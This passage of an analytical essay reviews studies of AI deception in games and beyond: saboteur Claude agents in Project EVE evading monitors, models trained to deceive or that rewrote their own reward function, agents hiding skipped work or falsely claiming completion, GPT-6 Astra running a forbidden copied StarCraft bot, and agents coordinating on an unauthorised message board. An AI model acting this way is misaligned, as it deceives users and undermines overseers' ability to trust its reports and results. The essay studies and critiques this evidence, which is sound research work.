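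The report concludes that AI deception works on AI systems and not yet on humans. Judging by its figures, however, most of the result may have a simpler explanation. The three models mostly left the human alone, and a player in that position can win without detecting anyone's lies. When a model captured a pile and chose whom to hurt, it chose another model 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent if it had chosen at random among its three opponents. Humans were eliminated first in only 3.5 per cent of games.

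It isn't clear why the models spared people. People may have talked them into it, which would make the people the better deceivers, or the models may have played badly for reasons unrelated to conversation.

The alliance bank was hardly tested against people, since the phrase appeared only 7 times in 607 games with human players. The report also counts 1,245 "gaslighting phrases" in those games, but 1,000 of these are the words "as promised", which a player might use after keeping a promise. The total is about 2.1 phrases per game, compared with 1.6 in games between models. The count does not show whether anyone believed the phrases.

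The data also have problems. The report gives a total of 698 games, but 146 and 605 add up to 751. It also treats 605 completed games as 605 different people, though it mentions players with different levels of experience, some of whom had presumably played before.

People played at least one turn in 3,505 sessions but completed only 605 of them. The report argues that the players who quit were not losing, since nobody had been eliminated in 98 per cent of the abandoned games. But a player can be short of chips and allies long before being eliminated. The report also says that some games ended early because the AI got stuck, which is a reason to doubt how well the bots worked in the completed games.

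None of this makes it likely that the models were secretly strong. People won too often for that, at every length of game.

### The word-trap game: people who were easier to beat

An older experiment found the opposite pattern. Yao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) introduced Adversarial Taboo, a conversation game between an attacker and a defender, in *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence*. Only the attacker knows the target word, and the attacker wins if the defender says it. The defender gets one guess at the word and wins if it is correct. If neither wins within ten turns, the game is a tie.

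On every turn, the attacker that played against people searched a collection of Reddit conversations for a post to which someone had replied with the target word, and sent that post. It had no plan for the conversation and no model of the person it was talking to.

The human defenders were native English speakers. Half of the 100 games were with people who thought they were having an ordinary chat, and half with people who knew the rules. The same attacker also played two chatbots that tried to guess the word:

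| Defender | Attacker won | Defender won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unaware of the game | 60.0% | – | 40.0% |
| People who knew the rules | 46.0% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| DialoGPT | 28.8% | 1.6% | 69.6% |
| ConceptFlow | 32.9% | 5.6% | 61.5% |

People who knew the rules said the word more often than DialoGPT, a chatbot built on the early language model GPT-2. With 50 games, the attacker's true win rate against these people could be from about 33 to 60 per cent, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The evidence that they said the word more often than the other chatbot, ConceptFlow, is weaker. People were also better than either chatbot at guessing the word, and many of the chatbots' games ended in a tie because little happened in them.

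With 50 games in each group, the fall from 60 to 46 per cent could easily be due to chance. Yao and colleagues take it as a sign that human defences worked, but knowing the rules may have helped people less than they conclude.

Although the attacker had learned nothing from playing against humans, it probably succeeded with them because it used posts that had already led a person to say the word. Another person will often reply in much the same way. A chatbot's replies are less like the original speaker's, so the same post is less likely to work on it.

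In the same paper, Yao and colleagues also trained an attacker on the replies that each chatbot actually gave. The effect depended on the chatbot. Against ConceptFlow with no defence, this training raised the attacker's win rate from 37.0 to 50.9 per cent. Against DialoGPT it lowered the rate from 29.3 to 16.3 per cent, which they attribute to DialoGPT's more varied replies.

The attacker probably did not deceive the people who knew the rules, since they knew that there was a hidden word and that their opponent wanted them to say it. They did not know which word it was, but the attacker did not need to give them a false belief. The people in the other group falsely believed that this was an ordinary chat, but that belief came from the researchers. Saying the word was also not clearly a mistake, because the rules require a relevant reply, which sometimes contains the word.

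The attacker is now outdated, since it could only pick from old posts. Later studies have used the game to train much more capable language models. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), a model learns by playing both roles against itself. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the game to teach models to anticipate an opponent. Agents trained this way would make much better opponents in a new experiment with people.

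### Why beating machines does not predict beating people

Agents that did well against machines in one game lost badly to people, while an attacker in the other game had modest results against machines but did better against people. The two results don't conflict, because the games require such different things from players.

In the word-trap game, an attacker wins if one person slips once within ten turns. The slip ends the game, so the person has no chance to learn from it. In So Long Sucker, an agent has to survive a long game against three opponents. A player who loses chips to a false promise may still be in the game to take revenge, and the others can see what happened. Even an agent that lies very well will lose if it captures piles badly or spends its turns attacking the wrong player.

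The tricks also suited different targets. Gemini's alliance bank worked against other language models, which may be too ready to take offers at face value. GPT-4.1 and o3 were similarly gullible in Liar's Poker. The word-trap attacker drew on human conversation, so it suited human targets. The adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained for the two-square task were also suited to their targets.

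An agent's win rate depends on its opponents and can rise or fall when they change. DeepRole's success against copies of itself carried over to human players. It had learned a generally sound way to play that did not depend on a quirk of its training partners.

Serrino and colleagues' method of filling one seat with either a person or an agent is a good way to study this because everything else stays the same. For So Long Sucker, a researcher could use the same three models in every game and fill the fourth seat with a person, another model or a simple program that plays sensibly and never talks. If the silent program won nearly 90 per cent of its games, as the human players did, resistance to lies would explain little of the humans' success. To measure deception itself, the researcher would count how often the fourth player accepted an offer that the proposing model had already written in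 its notepad that it planned to break.

### A saboteur in a real video game

Anthropic's Project EVE (2026) involved secret betrayal in an actual video game, but had no human victims. According to Dutchcowboys' *Claude speelt zelfstandig online game en leert zelfs zijn teamgenoten te verraden*, four agents running on Anthropic's model Claude played as a team in *EVE Frontier*, an online space game. Each had its own character and ship. They had to gather resources, build a base, defeat enemies and then build a large warship.

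In some runs, the researchers secretly instructed one of the four Claude agents to stop the team from completing its mission. The other three knew that there might be a saboteur among them, but not which agent it was.

The saboteurs usually worked covertly. They volunteered for important jobs and then delayed them, kept quiet about valuable resources and gave advice they knew was wrong. One held back scarce materials and secretly built a base of its own. Another proposed that the team ignore any information more than two minutes old, which made almost everything the team had learned useless but sounded prudent in a game where things change quickly. The others often accepted such proposals on their merits, without considering why a teammate might make them.

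The teammates almost never identified the saboteur, and when they became suspicious, they often suspected the wrong agent. In one run, a technical fault made an innocent agent's reports look contradictory, and the saboteur encouraged the suspicion. Anthropic also had separate AI models read the team's messages to look for saboteurs. When set to make few false accusations, these monitors caught 30 to 40 per cent of the saboteurs.

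Project EVE shows that Claude can deceive teammates when told to, as the saboteur was, but provides no evidence that it would choose to. It is also hard to tell how much the sabotage hindered teams. Even the best team without a saboteur got only about halfway to the warship, so a team's failure to build it doesn't show that the sabotage worked. Measuring the effect requires comparing how far teams got with and without a saboteur.

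The project doesn't show how well the same saboteur would do with people. Its teammates were copies of the same model, and they may have found its proposals persuasive because they would have made similar ones. EVE players have long experience of spies and traitors, a normal part of *EVE Online*, and might wonder at once who benefits from the two-minute rule. But people get tired and can't read every message from three busy teammates, so they could find it harder to catch a saboteur that works through small delays.

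Anthropic could test this by replacing one of the three loyal agents with an experienced player. Every hour, the player would estimate how likely each teammate was to be the saboteur. Some teams would need to have no saboteur, since a player who suspects everyone will catch every saboteur. Comparing the player's estimates with the game's logs would show whether the suspicions followed what the saboteur did, what it said, or neither.

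## Whether the findings hold beyond the game

A program that bluffs at poker might also bluff at Stratego, where the opponent has agreed to that kind of contest, or mislead a customer or colleague who hasn't. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because a bluff depends heavily on the rules of the game, which establish what a bet can mean and make it acceptable for the bet to mislead.

### How to test for transfer

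Most of the agents that beat people at games cannot deceive anyone outside their game. Pluribus outputs bets and AlphaStar outputs orders to units, so neither can mislead a customer. Even a close variant of a game can require new training, as when Sokota and colleagues trained a separate version of Ataraxos for Barrage. A developer could reuse the training method for fraud, but the deception would then come from the developer's choice of purpose.

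Language models are different, because a model that plays Mafia can also answer a customer's questions. A researcher could test for transfer as follows:

1. Make three copies of one language model. Train one at Mafia, where it has to lie to win, and train another for just as long on cooperative puzzles. Leave the last one as it is.
2. Have each copy sell second-hand bicycles to real people by chat. It knows that one bicycle has a cracked frame, and it is told to earn as much as it can. Buyers don't know which copy they are dealing with.
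3. Record whether the seller mentions the crack, whether the buyer ends up believing that the frame is sound, and what the buyer agrees to pay.

The copy trained on puzzles is a control, because any further training might make a model less honest. Suppose the Mafia copy hides the crack from 20 per cent of buyers and the others hide it from 10 per cent. Detecting that difference would take about 200 buyers for each copy, by the approximation used for the harbour feint.

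*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* reports that training at the word-trap game improved a model's reasoning, so something learned in a deceptive game can carry over to other tasks. A researcher could start by giving the bicycle test to that model and to the same model before that training.

Two experiments come closer to the question of honesty, though neither used a game. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) summarises both. Betley and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then misbehaved in areas unrelated to programming. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly serious tricks, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward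 function without being trained to. The rate of this rewriting rose from zero to a level that Starace and colleagues call non-trivial.

Dishonesty learned in a narrow setting can therefore spread. Lying in a game might not, because the model learned from the code examples to harm a user who trusted it, whereas a model trained on Mafia learns to lie to players who expect lies. It could learn to lie only to those players and stay honest with everyone else, as most poker players do.

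### Why a bluff might stay in the game

Starace and colleagues propose a scale for rating research on deceptive AI, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A rater scores each project from 1 to 4 on five measures: how many of five ethical principles its misuse would violate, how severe the harm could be, how hard it would be to undo, how many people it could reach, and how much it would affect vulnerable people. The highest score sets the project's level. Level 1 requires little more than ethics approval and documentation. At level 3, researchers must develop ways to detect the deception alongside the deception itself. At level 4, they must also notify regulators and undergo outside security audits.

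They applied the scale to eight published projects:

| Project | Principles | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Vulnerability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent for hidden-role games | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Solly (Liar's Poker) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Language-model agent for *Werewolf* | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cicero (*Diplomacy*) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model trained to supply insecure code | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
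| Model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| System that hides corporate benefits in draft laws | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Models trained on increasingly serious tricks | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Their reasons for the level 1 ratings make a good case that the deception would not transfer beyond the game. Solly's bids can mislead because the game supplies a fixed list of legal bids, hands of known size and a challenge that checks each bid against the digits. The hidden-role agent predicts how each possible action would change the other players' estimates of its role, then picks one that helps it without revealing that role. It can do this only because the game has a short list of roles that everyone knows, which a bicycle sale does not, and because the players reason about those roles in a predictable way.

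Deception in a game does limited harm because players have accepted that others will bluff and the result doesn't carry over to the next game. Expecting bluffs also affects what the experiments measure, because players discount what they hear. The same false statement might work better on a buyer in a real sale who expects an honest answer.

The case against transfer is weaker for agents that write. The *Werewolf* agent invents false claims in ordinary English, which any chat window accepts. Starace and colleagues therefore rate it level 2, arguing that the training process could carry over to other settings even if the trained model could not.

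These ratings estimate how bad misuse could be, so they are not evidence about whether deception transfers. The severity score explicitly excludes how likely misuse is. The scores also look less independent than the method requires. Each of the four game-playing agents has the same score in all five columns, which suggests that the raters relied on one overall impression of each agent rather than judging each column separately.

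Cicero's level 2 rating is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A project reaches level 3 when its deceptive mechanism is "directly transferable and scalable". Starace and colleagues say that game algorithms for building false trust rest on directly transferable principles, and that Cicero's method applies directly to deceptive communication in any text-based setting. That description fits level 3, so either the rating is too low or their general warning about games is too strong.

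The warning draws on their earlier review of 18 papers, which found that deceptive game agents share training methods and objectives with tools for fraud and disinformation. That similarity shows that a developer could build a fraud tool the same way, but not that an agent trained for a game would start defrauding people.

Their own research points to a kind of deception that depends less on a game's rules. They built a character for text-based role-playing games that infers what a player wants from what the player does and says, then gives advice that looks helpful but serves a different goal. Its inference component identified players' motivations with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, but their beliefs with only 49 per cent. These figures do not measure how often players followed the bad advice. Like the adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained, the character starts from a model of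 the person, and a program that recommends products could do the same.

### From one game to the next

If deceptiveness were a stable trait, a model that breaks commitments in one game should break them in another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested three language models in six games. All-AI groups of five played ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. Shi and colleagues counted a commitment as broken if the actual move differed from the announced one.

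The rates varied enormously when all five agents ran on the same model:

| Model | Example of a low rate | Example of a high rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (reward depends on the group's lowest effort) | 96.7% (splitting a restaurant bill) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishing a shared lake) | 98.6% (going to a bar that is fun only if uncrowded) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (reward depends on the group's lowest effort) | 61.9% (one player must pay or all lose) |

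Shi and colleagues write that the same model's rate ranged from 0 to 98.6 per cent, but the 0 was Claude's and the 98.6 was Llama's. Their main point still holds, since a model's rate in one game was a poor guide to its rate in another, even though the six games shared the same procedure and nearly the same prompts. It would presumably be a worse guide to behaviour outside games, such as in a bicycle sale, and Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

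Rates also changed within a game. When splitting the bill, Claude broke its word every time in the first round and in 6 per cent of cases in the second, after it had seen the results. The first-round figure is more relevant to someone who will deal with an agent only once.

Agents sometimes broke commitments without hurting anyone. In the restaurant game, five diners split the bill equally. Whatever the others order, a diner earns more points by ordering the expensive meal, but each diner earns 3 points if all five order the cheap meal and only 2 if all five order the expensive one. GPT agents broke their commitments in 96.7 per cent of cases, and all ended up with expensive meals. Llama agents broke theirs in 98.4 per cent of cases, but they did it by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 points each.

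In the conditions where agents broke the most commitments, their private plans had already described doing so more than 90 per cent of the time. Like Gemini's notepad entries in So Long Sucker, these plans are stronger evidence of deception than a changed move alone. But the planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the answers could differ.

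Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 points with four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 with four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. They conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding.

The payoffs make this explanation doubtful. If the four companions always ordered the expensive meal, Llama's average payoff would be 2 − 3.8q, where q is the share of rounds in which it ordered the cheap one. This implies that Llama ordered the cheap meal in 31 per cent of rounds among GPT agents and 52 per cent among Claude agents, which fits the companions' own earnings. Yet among copies of itself, which nearly always announced the expensive meal, Llama ordered the cheap one almost every time, which a model that took announcements at face value should not have done. Researchers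 could test what Llama was responding to by changing only the announcements it sees.

### Deception without an instruction

The strongest argument that deception will appear outside games is that a general-purpose model with a goal and information that others lack can gain by misleading them, whether or not it is playing a game. This argument does not assume that anything transfers from play.

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) built a game around that incentive, using a version of *Minecraft*. Four AI agents must each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is the "death room". Only one agent, the informed agent, knows which room is which, and the others do not know that any agent does. The agents can talk for 35 seconds before voting begins. An agent alone in a food room earns 2 points, two in the same food room earn 1 each, and three or more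 earn nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point.

If all four agents know the danger and spread over the three food rooms, they earn 1.5 points each on average. If one of the uninformed agents goes to the death room instead, the other three can each have a food room and earn 2. The informed agent therefore gains about half a point by keeping the secret, while the victim loses 2.5.

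In the prompt, Casey and colleagues told every agent to maximise its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret. They did not tell any model to deceive, but they acknowledge that the prompt makes dishonesty a rational strategy. They tested eight models, each in 49 games as the informed agent, and classified 73 per cent of the 392 games as deceptive. The rate was 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

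That 73 per cent depends on a broad definition, which counts an agent as deceptive even if it only keeps quiet. Grok kept quiet, or endorsed a plan that sent someone else to the death room, in 69 per cent of its games. Keeping quiet doesn't necessarily give the others a false belief. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 are clearer cases of deception, because they proposed the death room to another agent in 90 and 82 per cent of their games respectively.

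Even this active deception made little measurable difference to the victims. At least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 94 per cent of all games. The share was about the same whether the informed agent proposed that room or said nothing, probably because four agents facing four rooms tend to take one each. When the informed agent openly named the death room, the share fell only to 81 per cent, because the others often doubted the warning.

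The models also behaved very differently when all the agents learned that one of them knew where the death room was. Six of the eight models became much less deceptive, with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception falling from 90 per cent to zero and Claude Opus 5's from 100 to 18 per cent. Warnings were also far more effective. But the number of games classified as deceptive because of a false statement about a room or the agent's own knowledge rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied having the information when asked. Openness therefore appears to have reduced silence and misdirection but increased outright lying.

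Casey and colleagues expect the tendencies they measured to matter in the real world, because many deployed agents have goals and private information. That is plausible, but the rates are unlikely to be the same outside the game if a single sentence can change them so much. Casey and colleagues also note that a model might care less about the consequences of deception when it believes it is playing a game. A warning that the death room was permanently fatal lowered Claude Opus 5's rate from 100 to 76 per cent but did not substantially change the other models' behaviour, which may mean that the models did not take the deaths seriously.

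All the players were AI agents, so these experiments cannot show whether people would have been fooled. Any tendency the models had to deceive came from their general training, not from playing the game.

Ordinary work tasks provide better evidence about situations where nobody agreed to play a game. Casey and colleagues cite a study by Smyth and colleagues in which agents had to review a set of files. In most runs, the agents skipped some files, and in most of those runs they either hid the omission or falsely claimed to have finished. The result shows that such deception occurs outside games, but it gives no reason to think the agents learned it from games.

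### Honesty methods that worked in a new game

Casey and colleagues also tried two existing methods for making a language model more honest. Steering adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, pushing it in a direction associated with honest answers. The other method, called CATCH, trains the model to prefer honest answers while disturbing its inputs. The informed agent in these tests was Qwen3.6-27B, and the other three players were copies of Gemma 4 31B. Each row below covers 49 games:

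| Method | Deceptive games | Games in which another agent entered the death room | Games in which the informed agent had food to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Steering, weakest | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| Steering, moderate | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| Steering, strong | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Steering, strongest | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| CATCH | 6% | 22% | 37% |

The developers of these methods had worked with situations in which a model reports on itself, and had tested the methods on honesty benchmarks and *Among Us*. Casey and colleagues argue that success in Four Bridges is further evidence that the honesty generalises. The effect is large, and it is unlikely to be due to chance because results improved with each increase in steering. But Casey and colleagues tested only one model, both methods rely on the same data, and their co-author Tommaso Tosato helped to develop both methods.

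It is also unclear whether the methods made the model more honest or just more willing to share what it knows. Four Bridges can't distinguish the two, because it counts keeping a secret as deception. A researcher could test this by giving the same model a secret it should keep, such as another customer's address, and then asking for it. An honest model can refuse to answer, but a model that is just more willing to share will give the address away.

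Even if steering also makes a model more honest outside the game, that would not show that deception learned in one game spreads to other settings. Steering could be suppressing deceptive habits that the model acquired separately.

### Persuasion is not enough

Persuasion studies involve real people outside games. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

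Raising more money is strong evidence of influence but not necessarily of deception, because someone can do it by describing a charity accurately and well. Starace and colleagues count speakers as persuading if they act as though their claim is true, and as deceiving if they don't. By this definition, a seller who says a bicycle's frame is sound, believes it, and would ride the bicycle is persuading the buyer, even if the frame turns out to be cracked.

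They think this is easier to apply to software than to people, because the developer decides what the program treats as true. That works for Solly, whose developers know exactly which digits it holds, but less well for a language model, since nobody wrote down a list of the facts it accepts. A researcher would have to give the model a fact, check that it uses the fact correctly elsewhere, and then see whether it tells the donor something different.

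The donation result is also no evidence that skills learned in a game carry over to other settings, because a model can learn to persuade from the persuasive writing in its training data. To show that a game made the difference, researchers would have to compare the same model's success with donors before and after it trained on that game, and check whether any gain came from false claims.

### Cheating the test

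An agent can also break the rules without misleading its opponent. This happened in StarSkirmish, a contest run by Kai McPheeters in which language models write programs, or bots, that play *StarCraft: Brood War*, an older game than *StarCraft II*. According to Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft*, the incident took place on 2 October 2026 in Hillclimb, a longer version of the contest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were improving their bots to climb through five tiers of opponents, with the human-written bots Stardust and PurpleWave at the top.

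Astra's bot was failing to get ahead of Claude's and of Pluto, a human-written bot. Astra then downloaded Stardust, another human-written bot, and began running it in place of its own program. Bauer reports in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* that the models could practise against established bots but were expressly forbidden to read their source code. Separately, the *Stardust* project page prohibits entering modified copies in StarCraft AI competitions without the author's written consent.

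McPheeters identified the copied bot and restored Astra's earlier code so that it could continue, according to Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft*. A few hours later, he said Astra's bot was beating leading programs. He said Astra had become "frustrated" with its stronger opponents, but Playtech rightly points out that there is no evidence of this.

The copying undermined the contest's measurement, because any wins would have reflected the skill of Stardust's human author. It could also have misled McPheeters about how well Astra programs. It did not mislead the opposing bots, which would have faced Stardust's real moves whoever had submitted it.

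Whether Astra deceived McPheeters depends on whether it tried to pass off Stardust as its own work, for example by disguising the code or misreporting where it came from. Clubic mentions no such attempt. Casey and colleagues cite a case closer to deception, from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents, about 1,200 of them, worked together through a message board that nobody had authorised, and some experimented with concealing where their answers to tasks came from.
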